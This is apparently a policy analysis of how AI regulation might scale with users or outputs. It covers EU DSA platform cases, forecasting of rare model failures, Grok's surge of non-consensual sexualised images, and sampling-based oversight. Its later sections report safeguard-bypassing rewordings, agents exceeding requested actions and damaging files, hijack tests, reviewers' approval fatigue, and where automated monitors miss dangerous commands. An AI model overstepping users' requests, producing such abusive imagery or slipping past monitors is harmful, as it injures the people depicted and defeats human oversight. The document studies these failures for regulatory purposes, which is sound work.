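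Zalando, a German online fashion shop, sells its own stock and other sellers' products. Only the other sellers' part of the site is an online platform under the DSA, because Zalando itself provides the information about its own stock. More than 83 million people used the site each month. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *The General Court dismisses Zalando's appeal against the designation* (2025), Zalando argued that only about 30 million should count, based on the other sellers' share of sales.

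The General Court ruled against Zalando in September 2025, holding that a person counts as a user if they see other sellers' information, even if they buy nothing. Zalando could not tell which visitors had seen this information. When Zalando and another seller offered the same product, both used the same page, and shoppers learned who the seller was only after choosing a size. The court allowed the Commission to assume that all 83 million visitors had seen the information. A&L Goodbody's *Zalando v Commission* (2025) notes that Zalando could have used a lower figure if it had had a reliable way to calculate one. The EU's chemicals law, REACH, treats missing data similarly.

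Garot's *On the importance of "average monthly active recipients" (AMAR)* explains the other rules for counting. A platform may not leave out people who haven't registered or who refuse cookies. It should avoid counting the same person twice, and should exclude bots where possible. The shortest visit that counts can range from 3 to 45 seconds, depending on the service. Companies therefore use different methods, which can produce different totals. The court was not worried that some might overcount, because the count only has to place a company correctly above or below the threshold.

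An exact user count does matter for the supervision fee that designated companies pay, because the fee depends partly on that count. Meta and TikTok challenged their fees, and the General Court annulled the decisions that set them because the Commission had not adopted its counting method through the proper legislative procedure. The court left the fees in place temporarily and gave the Commission a year to correct the error. The Commission appealed.

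These cases suggest that an AI law could use a rough count to decide who has a duty, but would need a much more accurate one if each extra output increased a fee or a fine. Even a threshold is hard to enforce if companies disclose too little. Mason Hayes & Curran's *EU General Court issues judgments on the Digital Services Act* says that many platforms disclose only that they have fewer than 45 million users, a practice the court noted without criticising. A regulator cannot tell from such a statement whether a platform has 4 million users or 44 million.

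### Amazon's case against counting

Amazon accepted that its shop had more than 45 million users, but argued that the number was the wrong test. It said shops do not create the risks to elections and public debate that social networks do. It also claimed dangerous and counterfeit products are more common on small marketplaces, because large ones have reputations to protect. Amazon wanted the Commission to consider the nature of each service as well as its size.

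The General Court rejected all of Amazon's arguments in November 2025. It observed that a marketplace with many users can expose more people to a dangerous product, and that even if Amazon had checked its listings well so far, it might not always do so. Before proposing the law, the Commission had considered judging services individually, but decided that this would be slower, more expensive and less certain. Amazon did not dispute that individual assessment would take longer and cost the Commission more.

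Both sides could be right about risk. Suppose one marketplace has 100 million users and another has a million, and that one in 10,000 users of the large one buys something dangerous each year, compared with one in 1,000 users of the small one. The large marketplace is ten times safer for each customer, as Amazon would say, but 10,000 of its customers buy something dangerous, compared with 1,000 at the small one. Amazon's argument is stronger if there are many small marketplaces. A hundred of them would together have 100,000 such customers, and none would reach the threshold.

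EU legislators have wide discretion in this area, so Amazon had to show that their choice to count users was "manifestly inappropriate", which is difficult. The court did not have to decide whether counting users was the best policy. Amazon gave the court no estimate of what the necessary changes to its computer systems would cost. The judgment is therefore good authority that legislators may base duties on a user count, but it is weak evidence that doing so is good policy.

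Another EU law, the Digital Markets Act, gives companies more room to argue. It regulates the market power of large technology companies, and a company that meets its numerical thresholds can argue that the numbers are misleading in its case. In June 2026, the General Court annulled the designation of Facebook's Marketplace but upheld that of Meta's Messenger. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *General Court partially annuls Meta's designation as a gatekeeper under the DMA*, the Commission's method of identifying business users had become inadequate after Meta changed Marketplace in 2023. Closer examination may produce fairer decisions, but it also gives companies more to challenge in court.

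Zalando and Amazon have both appealed to the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court. Zalando argues, among its six grounds, that the General Court wrongly presumed what users had seen and reversed the burden of proof, according to MLex's *Zalando appeal of platform classification published in EU Official Journal* (2026). The Commission has also appealed in the Amazon case, even though it won, because it thinks the judges should not have let Amazon challenge some of the DSA's provisions, according to MLex's *Amazon ruling over Digital Services Act obligations challenged by EU Commission* (2026).

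### Many readers, little harm

Wikipedia is a better example than Amazon of a popular, low-risk service. About 26 million people in Britain use it each month. A service falls into Category 1 of the Online Safety Act if it has more than 34 million monthly British users and recommends content to them, or more than 7 million if users can also forward or share other people's content. The Wikimedia Foundation, the charity that hosts Wikipedia, feared that the lower threshold would apply.

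The foundation challenged the regulations that set these thresholds, arguing that the minister should have considered how user numbers and features affect how quickly and easily content spreads. The government had meant to regulate social networks where anonymous posts go viral, while people usually go to Wikipedia to look something up. In 2024 the foundation received 664 requests to remove material from all its sites and had to comply with four. TikTok received 375,899 reports of illegal content and removed 63,723 items. The comparison is not quite fair, because Wikipedia's volunteers delete most bad content themselves, in a median time of 61 seconds, and that content never leads to a request. But a service that corrects its mistakes within a minute or so probably needs less supervision.

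Wikimedia told the court that it might cut its British readership by about three quarters, to below 7 million. This would have been the same kind of avoidance as on the pig farms, but it would have harmed the people the law was supposed to protect.

The High Court dismissed the claim in August 2025. JURIST's *UK court dismisses challenge to anticipated government categorization of Wikipedia* (2025) quotes the judge's warning that the ruling did not give the government and Ofcom "a green light" to significantly impede Wikipedia's work. The government had not challenged the evidence that Wikipedia was valuable and posed little threat. The judge said any official decision that significantly affected Wikipedia's ability to operate would probably be unlawful unless the authorities could justify it.

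Ofcom published its list of services in July 2026, and Wikipedia was not in Category 1. The Signpost (2026), a newspaper written by Wikipedia's volunteers, attributes this to "a novel reading of the law". PPC Land's *Wikipedia escapes Category 1 status but stays on Ofcom watch list* (2026) reports that Ofcom is keeping Wikipedia under review, so the decision could still change. The EU has classed Wikipedia as a very large online platform since 2023, which gives it the same kinds of duty as TikTok. A user threshold without an exception for low-risk services will catch some services that need little oversight, but adding an exception gives regulators much more to decide.

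### ChatGPT as a search engine

On 31 August 2026, the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine. ChatGPT has until January 2027 to comply with the additional duties, according to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. Creatives Unite's *Commission* reports that it is the first AI chatbot in this category. ChatGPT's search function had an average of 159.1 million monthly users in the EU in the six months to the end of March, about three and a half times the threshold. Reddit, which the Commission designated on the same day, had 57.2 million, and the games platform Roblox had 46.6 million. The chatbot Grok, whose image generation the Commission began investigating in January 2026, is covered by the Digital Services Act as part of X, and its users are not counted separately.

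The Commission had to fit a chatbot into a law written for other services. ChatGPT's answers come from OpenAI's own system, which makes them more like Zalando's own stock than other sellers' listings. But the DSA also covers search engines, which it defines as services that let people search, in principle, all websites. In *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) say they first argued for classifying ChatGPT as a search engine in 2023, when it was about to gain web access. A chatbot with as many users but no web search might not qualify, even if it gave worse answers about medicines.

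It is less clear which of ChatGPT's answers the duties cover. Vermeulen and Lemoine write that the duties apply to the search function, and that only a fraction of ChatGPT's users use it. Search Engine Journal says that the Commission designated ChatGPT itself. The Commission called it a "hybrid service" that responds to prompts, including by searching the web, according to Euronews' *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (2026). If the duties cover only search, OpenAI might have to assess the risk of a wrong paracetamol dose when ChatGPT looked it up online, but not when the model answered from its training, even though a parent might not notice the difference.

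OpenAI will have to assess and reduce risks to children and to users' mental well-being, submit to audits and give researchers access to data. None of this compensates the parent for the wrong dose. The DSA's appeal procedures let users of online platforms contest decisions such as removing a post or suspending an account. OpenAI therefore has the DSA's system-wide duties for ChatGPT but not most of its duties to individual users, who still have to rely on liability law when an answer harms them.

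The DSA also counts people rather than outputs. Someone who asks ChatGPT one question a month adds as much to the user total as someone who asks 50 a day. An AI agent that carried out 100,000 searches for one person would add one user at most, and might add none if the company treated the agent as a bot.

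## Whether harm rises in proportion to output

Most of the examples so far have used a fixed error rate and a fixed average harm, so ten times the output does ten times the harm. If they rise with output, a large operator does more harm per output than a small one, which strengthens the case for giving it heavier duties. If they fall, the case is weaker.

### OpenAI's mental health figures

Hilbert puts the number of ChatGPT users with possible signs of psychosis or mania at 630,000 a week, based on a rate of 0.07% from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). OpenAI also estimates that 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, which is 1.35 million people out of 900 million. Some people show both, so adding the two numbers would count them twice.

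ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users when OpenAI published these estimates, according to Raicu's *About Chatbot Psychosis*. The same percentage of those users came to 560,000 people. Raising the number to 630,000 assumes that the next 100 million users resemble the first 800 million. OpenAI warns that its estimates may change materially as its methods improve and its users' behaviour changes.

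Signs this rare are also hard to count. OpenAI accepts some false alarms so that it misses fewer real cases. Suppose 0.03% of users show signs of psychosis or mania, and OpenAI's system finds all of them but also wrongly flags 0.04% of everyone else. OpenAI would report a rate of 0.07%, and more than half of the flagged users would have been flagged wrongly.

The figure includes people who were ill before they opened the app, people who got worse because of its replies and people whom it persuaded to see a doctor, so it doesn't show that ChatGPT made anyone ill. Estimating the harm would require knowing how often the replies were bad and how often a bad reply led to harm. If 5% of the 630,000 got a bad reply and one in a hundred of those came to serious harm as a result, the total would be 315 people a week. If the rates were 20% and one in ten, it would be 12,600. Hilbert treats reported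 numbers as minimums, but this one could easily be far too high as a measure of harm.

### What small tests miss

Operators usually estimate error rates by testing, and a test contains far fewer queries than the system will later receive. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to forecast failures too rare to appear in a test.

Because a language model's replies vary, it might refuse a dangerous request 9,999 times and comply once. Jones and colleagues define a test query's failure probability as the chance that one reply to it will show the unwanted behaviour. They measure it by asking the same query many times, or by using the probability that the model assigns to a particular harmful sentence. Even a test with no failures is informative, because some queries have a higher failure probability than others.

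They then take the ten highest probabilities and convert each one, p, into a score, −log(−log p). When they plot these scores against the logarithm of how rare each one was in the test, the points often lie close to a straight line. Extending the line gives a forecast for queries too rare to have appeared in the test.

For example, suppose the worst of 100 queries fails once in 10,000 tries (10⁻⁴), and the worst of 1,000 fails once in 1,000 (10⁻³). The exponent has shrunk by a quarter, from 4 to 3. On a straight line it shrinks by another quarter each time the number of queries rises tenfold:

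| Queries | Exponent | How often the worst query fails |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 3 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 10,000 | 2.25 | 1 in 178 |
| 100,000 | 1.69 | 1 in 49 |
| 1 million | 1.27 | 1 in 18 |

Jones and colleagues used tests of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast how bad the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000 would be. The queries asked for instructions for making ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological substances. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, was too low 72% of the time.

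The forecasts were off by a factor of about 50 on average, so the 28% that missed by more than a factor of ten must have been off by a factor of more than 1,000 on average. Many of these probabilities were tiny. Forecasting one in a billion instead of one in a million matters a great deal to an operator with billions of queries, though it may not matter much to one with 90,000.

The method also relies on only ten points, so a slightly different test can give a different line. The simulated deployments were at most a thousand times larger than the tests, but going from 1,000 test queries to a billion real ones is a millionfold increase. Jones and colleagues assumed that the test and the deployment draw on the same mix of queries, though they acknowledge that attackers will adapt.

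Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, found that the forecast can fail badly on real prompts. They took prompts sent to ChatGPT-style services that researchers had marked as toxic, and measured the chance that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models. One cause of such errors is a kind of query too rare to appear in the test. If one prompt in 100 million makes a model likely to comply with a forbidden request, a test of a million prompts will probably contain no such prompts, while ten billion real prompts will contain about a hundred. Schwarzer and Niekum propose training models to fail more predictably, which greatly improved the forecasts in two artificial settings.

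OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) describes replaying past ChatGPT conversations with a new model, drawing on about 1.3 million of them. When the rate of a type of misbehaviour changed by at least half, the simulation predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time, compared with 54% for tests built from difficult prompts. But *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) points out that the method loses precision when failures are rare enough. A failure that happens in one conversation in a million would appear only about once in the whole collection.

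If the mix of queries stays the same, each output is no more dangerous at high volume, so ten times as many queries produce ten times as many failures on average. The number of failures can still exceed what a test led the operator to expect. Suppose one query in 100,000 fails half the time and the rest never fail. A test of 1,000 queries has a 99% chance of missing the problem, and a system that passed would then produce about 5,000 failures in a billion outputs.

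Harm can grow faster than output if people share the queries that work. Someone who discovers on the 100,000th attempt that a certain wording gets past a model's safeguards can post it online, and everyone who copies it skips the 99,999 failures. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) found in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* that even innocent rewordings can change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. Repeating a request unchanged can also produce a harmful answer. They put 313 harmful requests to a version of Meta's Llama model, without any tricks to get around its safeguards. The model's single most predictable reply was harmful for 1.6% of the requests, but 74% drew a harmful reply at least once in 10,000 attempts.

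### New kinds of harm

Multiplying the harm per output by the number of outputs also fails when volume creates a different kind of harm. McKenna and Hartzog call this "scale is different" and describe four ways it can happen.

An activity may begin to affect other people as it grows. A person who takes a DNA test reveals something about their relatives, and a company with data on enough people can draw conclusions about others with similar characteristics.

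New problems may appear as output grows. One shop's facial recognition system might mistake a customer for a thief, but if every street and shop had one, nobody could go anywhere anonymously. A false story misleads the people who believe it, but many such stories can make people doubt that anything is true. Such effects may be negligible until volume reaches a certain level. McKenna and Hartzog compare them with herd immunity, because vaccinating 80% of the people needed to reach it doesn't give a population 80% of the effect.

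Volume may also change how people judge an activity. Reading a stranger's LinkedIn profile seems harmless, but one company used bots to copy profiles, then told employers which of their staff might be about to leave. Finally, legal remedies may stop working, because someone who could sue over one lie could not sue over each of a million automated ones.

Only new victims and new problems are reasons to expect harm to grow faster than output. Changes in judgement and remedies affect whether people notice the harm and what they can do about it. McKenna and Hartzog argue from examples and don't measure how quickly these harms grow, so a regulator could not use their account to choose a threshold.

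Harm may depend on the combined volume of many operators, as with the small chemical importers under REACH. Zale's *When Everything is Small* describes how laws lightly regulate small activities such as letting out a home, even though enough short lets can deprive a city of long-term rental housing.

McKenna and Hartzog take another example from the philosophers Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman. Suppose ten employers each reject 20% of qualified applicants for a silly reason, such as the layout of their CVs. If each employer has its own silly reason, an applicant has about a one-in-10-million chance of being rejected by all ten. If they all use the same screening system, the chance is 20%. With a million qualified applicants, the employers make about two million wrongful rejections in either case, but with the shared system they all fall on the same 200,000 people, who are rejected by all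 ten employers.

### A much worse bad year

Correlated failures can concentrate harm in time as well as on particular people. Suppose 1,000 clinics use AI to calculate doses, and a system has a 1% chance each year of developing a fault that injures ten patients at every clinic using it. The average is 100 injured patients a year whether each clinic has its own system or all of them share one. The bad years look very different:

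| | Separate systems | One shared system |
|---|---|---|
| Average injured per year | 100 | 100 |
| Typical year | About 100 | 0 |
| One-in-a-hundred year | About 180 | 10,000 |
| One-in-a-hundred year with 10,000 clinics | About 1,240 | 100,000 |

When clinics use separate systems, their good and bad luck largely cancels out, so harm in a bad year gets proportionally closer to the average as the number of clinics grows. With ten times as many clinics, harm in a bad year is only about seven times greater. When the clinics share one system, nothing cancels out, and harm in a bad year is ten times greater.

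The formula for expected total harm gives the same answer for both columns as long as the average injury is equally severe, which it probably isn't. If hospitals had enough antidote for 500 patients a year, they could treat everyone injured by separate systems, even in a very bad year. With the shared system, 9,500 patients would go without antidote in the one year it caused injuries. The average harm per error would then be higher for the shared system, even though the error rate was the same. A regulator that looked only at recent injuries would be likely to miss this, since the shared system injures nobody in 99 years out of 100.

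Sharing has an advantage too, because one correction protects every clinic. But the clinics get that benefit only after someone has found the fault.

### Nine days of Grok

The best-documented case of a sudden rise in harmful output involves Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. Users of X can publicly ask Grok's account to alter a photograph, and it posts the result. On 31 December 2025, Musk shared an image Grok had made of him in a bikini. Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in the nine days from then to 8 January, compared with 311,762 in the nine days before, according to the New York Times article *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026).

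The Times used two AI models to analyse 525,000 of the images, one to find women and the other to find sexual content, and reporters checked a selection by hand. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British non-profit, classed 12,995 of a random sample of 20,000 images from an 11-day period as sexualised, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) gives a separate estimate, and Indicator's *Grok brings nonconsensual image abuse to the masses* reports another by the AI detection company Copyleaks.

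| Estimate by | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New York Times | Sexualised images of women | At least 41% of images, or 1.8 million |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | Sexualised images of women, men or children | 65% of images, or 3 million |
| AI Forensics | People in minimal clothing | 53% of images |
| Copyleaks | Non-consensual sexualised images | About one a minute in the images it observed on 31 December |

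Sampling error explains almost none of the gap between 41% and 65%, since a random sample of 20,000 is accurate to within about one percentage point. The Times counted only women and aimed to be conservative, while the Center counted everyone and included people in swimwear. The Center's total works out to 190 images a minute, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. Copyleaks' figure was far lower, but it covered only the images the company observed on the first day of the surge. A regulator that set duties by the number of harmful outputs would have to define "harmful" very precisely.

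The Center's figure for children is less certain. The Center found 101 sexualised images of children in its sample, and from these it estimated a total of more than 23,000. With sampling error alone, the true number could be between about 19,000 and 28,000, and the Center may also have misjudged some people's ages.

Grok's output rose 14-fold, but none of these estimates covers the nine days before the surge. If 41% of the earlier images were also sexualised images of women, the harm rose in proportion to output. If only 5% were, it rose about 115-fold. The share probably increased a lot, because requests to undress people were a large part of the surge. Grok also posted its images publicly, which showed other users what it would make. The error rate therefore seems to have risen along with the volume, so multiplying December's error rate by January's volume would have badly underestimated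 the harm.

*@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026) describes how Grok made this abuse easier. Before, someone had to find a suitable tool, upload a photograph, generate the image in private and post it somewhere else. On X, a single public request replaced all these steps.

X limited image generation to paying users on 8 January, which greatly reduced the number of images. About a week later it said it would stop Grok's account on X from making images of real people in revealing clothing. But Fontana and colleagues found that Grok had complied with a user's request for a sexualised image of a real person in 1,526 (3.05%) of 50,041 public conversations from February and March in which it had made an image. The share is 2.94% without the 57 cases in which users presented themselves as the person in the picture.

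The restrictions did not necessarily cut the rate from 65% to 3%. The Center judged only the images, while Fontana and colleagues also required an explicit request and had a person check every case that their AI model flagged. They had no data from before the restrictions, so they cannot say whether the rate fell. They also couldn't see what people made privately in Grok's app or on its website, where the restrictions did not apply.

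### Why harm may grow more slowly

An operator whose system produces more outputs will usually find faults sooner. Suppose a fault injures someone once in a million outputs, and the operator corrects it 30 days after the tenth injury. An operator with 10 million outputs a year takes a year to reach ten injuries and causes about one more before the correction. An operator with a billion reaches ten in less than four days and causes about 82 more. The larger operator has a hundred times the output but injures only about eight times as many people, 92 against 11. If it corrected the fault one day after the tenth injury instead of 30, it would injure about 13.

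Wide use can also reveal faults that testing missed, as it can with drugs. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026), an article on OpenAI's alignment blog, describes using AI models to find such faults by examining how users respond.

OpenAI's mental health figures give some evidence that corrections can outpace growth. After working with more than 170 clinicians, OpenAI estimated that an update had cut the rate of unsatisfactory replies in mental health conversations by 65% to 80%, depending on the subject. Even with a 65% cut, the number of unsatisfactory replies would have fallen by about 60% as ChatGPT grew from 800 million to 900 million users. However, OpenAI set the standard and measured the results itself, and the clinicians agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time about which replies were acceptable. The improvement also depended on OpenAI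 deciding to make it, since high volume can reveal a fault without giving the operator any reason to correct it.

The same people may also cause harm repeatedly. In Fontana and colleagues' data, 839 users made the 1,526 requests. About a fifth of these users asked more than once, and they accounted for 56% of the requests. The nine most active users made about 310, or 20%. X might have prevented a fifth of the abuse by blocking those nine accounts, provided their owners didn't open new ones. If output grows because existing users ask for more, the number of users will grow more slowly than the number of outputs.

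More output can mean more harm even when the number of people at risk stays the same. By Hilbert's figures, the 630,000 ChatGPT users with signs of psychosis or mania each send about three messages a week that show those signs. If the same users sent six a week, they would each have twice as many chances to get a reply that made things worse.

People can also adapt. McKenna and Hartzog give the example of electric cars, which endangered pedestrians who were used to hearing an engine. Regulators required the cars to make artificial noise, but once most cars are quiet, people will probably learn to look instead of listen. Parents may similarly learn to check a chatbot's advice about doses as they hear of more mistakes.

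People can lose something by adapting. A woman who has seen how Grok altered other people's photographs may stop posting her own. The number of abusive images might then fall because there would be fewer photographs to alter, but a count of Grok's outputs would not include what she had given up.

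## Whether oversight can keep up with output

An operator can check outputs to show that its system is safe enough, or to stop harmful outputs before they reach anyone. Showing that a system is safe enough usually takes far less work, but the amount depends on what the law requires the operator to prove.

### How many outputs to check

Suppose a regulator wants 95% confidence that a system's error rate is below p. A reviewer picks n outputs at random and finds nothing harmful. If the true rate were p, this would happen with probability (1 − p)^n, so the sample has to be large enough to bring that probability down to 5%:

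(1 − p)^n = 0.05

When p is small, (1 − p)^n is very close to e^(−pn). The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, so pn must be about 3, which gives:

n = 3/p

To show that a system's failure rate is below one in 10,000, a reviewer must check 30,000 outputs and find no failures. That number does not depend on how much the system produces, so the work is the same for an operator of any size.

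Drug regulators use the same rule, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains. If a reaction never appears among 3,000 trial patients, its true rate could still be as high as one in 1,000.

The work does grow with volume if the law limits the number of harmful outputs instead of the rate. To stay below K harmful outputs a year, an operator needs an error rate below K/N, and must therefore check 3N/K outputs. With a limit of 100 and two minutes per review:

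| Outputs a year | Error rate to prove | Reviews | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | Below 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 1,000 |
| 1 billion | Below 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 1 million |

Both operators have to review 3% of their outputs, which takes half of one person's working year at the smaller operator and about 500 full-time staff at the larger one. A fixed limit on the rate of harmful outputs is cheaper for the large operator because it is weaker. A rate of one in 10,000 allows 100,000 harmful outputs in a billion.

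A system that complies with the limit can also often fail the test. If its true failure rate were half the limit, the sample would contain at least one failure 78% of the time, and the operator would be unable to prove compliance. To have a 95% chance of passing, the system would need a rate about one sixtieth of the limit. A regulator could make the test fairer by allowing up to ten failures in a larger sample of about 17/p outputs. The system at half the limit would then pass about three times in four, but the reviewer would have to check 170,000 outputs instead of 30,000.

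An operator can review far fewer outputs by checking for only one kind of harm. If the limit of 100 applied only to dangerous medicine doses, and 1% of a billion outputs concerned medicines, the reviewers would need to check 300,000 outputs instead of 30 million. The operator would also have to show that its method of sorting outputs by subject missed few of those about medicines.

### Sampling in factories

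Manufacturers have used sampling for decades. *What is Acceptance Sampling?*, from the American standards agency NIST, traces its use to testing bullets in the Second World War. Testing a bullet destroys it, so the army could not test them all. Inspectors took a random sample from each batch and accepted or rejected the whole batch based on the result.

The best-known international standard is ISO 2859, from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). Under its usual level of inspection, the sample grows much more slowly than the batch, according to the copy of the table published by QCADVISOR (2023), a quality control company:

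| Batch size | Items to inspect | Share of batch |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 80 | 8% |
| 100,000 | 500 | 0.5% |
| 1 million | 1,250 | 0.125% |
| 1 billion | 1,250 | 0.000125% |

A sample of 1,250 is enough to catch a badly wrong batch, but not to rule out rare faults. By the 3/p rule, finding no defects in 1,250 items shows only that fewer than about one in 400 is defective. A billion outputs could still include up to 2.4 million harmful ones.

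ISO's *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2026) is meant only to press producers to keep their average quality at an agreed level, while limiting the customer's risk of accepting "the occasional poor lot". The U.S. Department of Defense's *Sampling Procedures and Tables for Inspection by Attributes* (1989), a closely related standard with the same basic tables, warns that its plans are unsuitable where defect rates are a few parts per million. It also specifies that agreeing on an acceptable average does not entitle the supplier to deliver any defective unit. A buyer can therefore judge batches by their average and still hold the supplier responsible for each item. Similarly, a regulator could check an AI operator's error rate without taking away the claims of people harmed by a single output.

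The most useful part of these standards for AI may be the rules on when to inspect more. Under the American version, inspectors switch to stricter checks if they reject two batches within a run of five. If they reject five batches under the stricter checks, sampling stops until the supplier corrects the cause. A supplier with a good record can earn lighter checks. The amount of inspection therefore depends on past results as well as batch size. Under similar rules for AI, a small operator with a poor record could face more checks than a large one with a good record.

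ISO intends its standard for a continuing series of batches from one producer using one process. Replacing an AI model changes the process, so the old model's good record should not count toward the new one.

### Reviewers who miss what they are looking for

The 3/p rule assumes that the reviewer recognises every harmful output. If reviewers miss half of them, the sample has to be twice as large. Rare errors are especially hard to catch. A full-time reviewer checking 30 outputs an hour would see a one-in-a-million failure about once every 17 years, and would have to be attentive enough to recognise it.

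Much of the recent evidence comes from coding agents, which ask the user's permission before running commands. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment with its own coding agent. A research company paid 1,053 testers to work in a test environment. Partway through each session, it replaced one permission request with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what for. Only 143 (13.6%) refused the command.

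The testers also got worse as requests mounted up, blocking about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. This decline is consistent with approval fatigue, in which people stop reading requests because they have had so many. But fatigue explains only part of the failure, since testers missed about five in six dangerous commands even early in a session.

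The testers' own code was not at risk, which probably made them less careful. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found a similar problem in research on automation bias, the tendency to trust automated output too much and ignore evidence against it. Of the nine studies in the survey that found automation bias, five used online workers who had no stake in the task. The four studies that found none all gave experts tasks from their own field. Some studies did find bias among experts working in their own field, but their evidence was much weaker.

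Experts are also prone to automation bias. Bauer cites a 2023 study in which 40 clinicians looked for torn knee ligaments on scans, and automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with AI help. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 participants were less likely to correct a wrong AI suggestion when correcting it took extra work. An operator that makes reviewers fill in a form for each rejection but lets them approve with one click is therefore likely to get more approvals.

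People can also trust AI too little. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people from the US Military Academy with the general public and found that both groups rejected correct AI advice more often than they accepted wrong advice. Reviewers with this tendency would let fewer harmful outputs through but also block many good ones.

### Approval by habit

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97% of its permission requests without change, according to Anthropic. Anthropic's earlier post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* put the share at 93%. Neither figure proves that users are careless, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% of requests if 97% were safe. The same users reject 39% of the agent's proposed plans, which suggests that they read plans more closely, though people can also reject a plan for reasons unrelated to safety.

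Interviews and surveys support both explanations. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, concludes that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep work moving rather than growing trust.

Many users stop reviewing altogether. In a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions, the user turns off permission requests from the start. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling people's files. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them, and in 80 of those the user had set the agent to act without asking, often to avoid answering hundreds of requests in a session. In 31 of the 105, the request showed a command without explaining what it would do to the files. Because the reports cover only cases in which something went wrong, they cannot be used to estimate how often unreviewed actions do damage.

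Asking less often seems an obvious remedy. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) reports Anthropic's figure that confining the agent to a sandbox, a closed-off part of the computer where it can do little damage, cut requests by 84%. But fewer requests do not always lead to better decisions, as Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, found in an experiment with 113 people who did not work in software. They supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested, such as reading private messages:

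| How the system asked | Average requests per person | Approved, of the unrequested actions it asked about |
|---|---|---|
| About every action | 18 | 40% |
| Only about actions an automated check had flagged | 10 | 46% |
| According to rules the person had set beforehand | 10.9 | 67% |

People who set their own rules approved the most, although they answered far fewer requests than people the system asked every time. They mostly chose "ask me" over "always" or "never", which put off the decision. The comparison is imperfect, because people who chose "never" for a category did not see requests about it, and Yan did not assign everyone to the groups at random. Some approvals were probably sensible. For example, nearly everyone let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, though nobody had asked it to.

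The second row matters most for regulators who want a person to have the final word. The automated check flagged all seven unrequested actions, but people then approved nearly half of them. People whom the system asked about every action spent an average of eight seconds on each decision, so the two minutes per review assumed above may be an overestimate.

An operator could measure how attentive its reviewers are by planting errors among the outputs they check. Anthropic's testers encountered planted errors, and airports similarly project images of weapons onto X-rays of luggage. Planted errors would also give reviewers something to find more often than once in 17 years.

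### Automated review

An automated check can examine every output and isn't subject to fatigue. In the experiment with 1,053 testers, Anthropic's check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands regardless of session length, while the method Anthropic wanted to replace blocked 13.6%. Anthropic was evaluating its own product, but small flaws in the experiment's design could not explain a gap that wide.

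Anthropic's check works in two stages. A fast filter examines each action that could do real damage and errs towards blocking it. A slower check then reviews only the actions the filter flagged. The first stage wrongly flags 8.5% of harmless actions. The second lowers this to 0.4% but lets a few more dangerous actions through.

Measured rates of missed dangers vary enormously:

| Test of Anthropic's check | Dangerous actions missed | False alarms |
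|---|---|---|
| Real cases in which the agent had overstepped (52) | 17% | – |
| Artificial attempts to leak data (1,000) | 5.7% | – |
| Real actions by Anthropic's staff (10,000) | – | 0.4% |
| Dangerous commands shown to the testers (1,053) | 11% | – |
| Outside test with deliberately ambiguous tasks (253 actions) | 81% | 19.8% |

The 17% comes from only 52 real cases, so the true figure could be anywhere from about 8% to 30%. BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes the outside test, which deliberately used vague instructions and relied partly on another Claude model to judge the results, so its 81% is not a good estimate for everyday use. The test does show that a miss rate depends on the tasks as much as on the check itself, so a regulator that required "a miss rate below 20%" would have to specify the test.

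A perfect score is also weaker evidence than it appears. In a test by the company Trajectory Labs, none of 720 attempts to hijack Anthropic's newest models with malicious instructions succeeded. If the attempts were independent, the 3/p rule would put the success rate below about 0.4%. But the testers tried 72 scenarios ten times each. If the ten attempts at a scenario tend to end the same way, the results rule out only a weakness that affects more than about 4% of scenarios.

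### Shared blind spots

Anthropic uses one Claude model to check the actions of another. Bauer, who runs a compliance firm, considers this kind of setup a central weakness, because a checker built on the same model as the system it checks may make the same mistakes.

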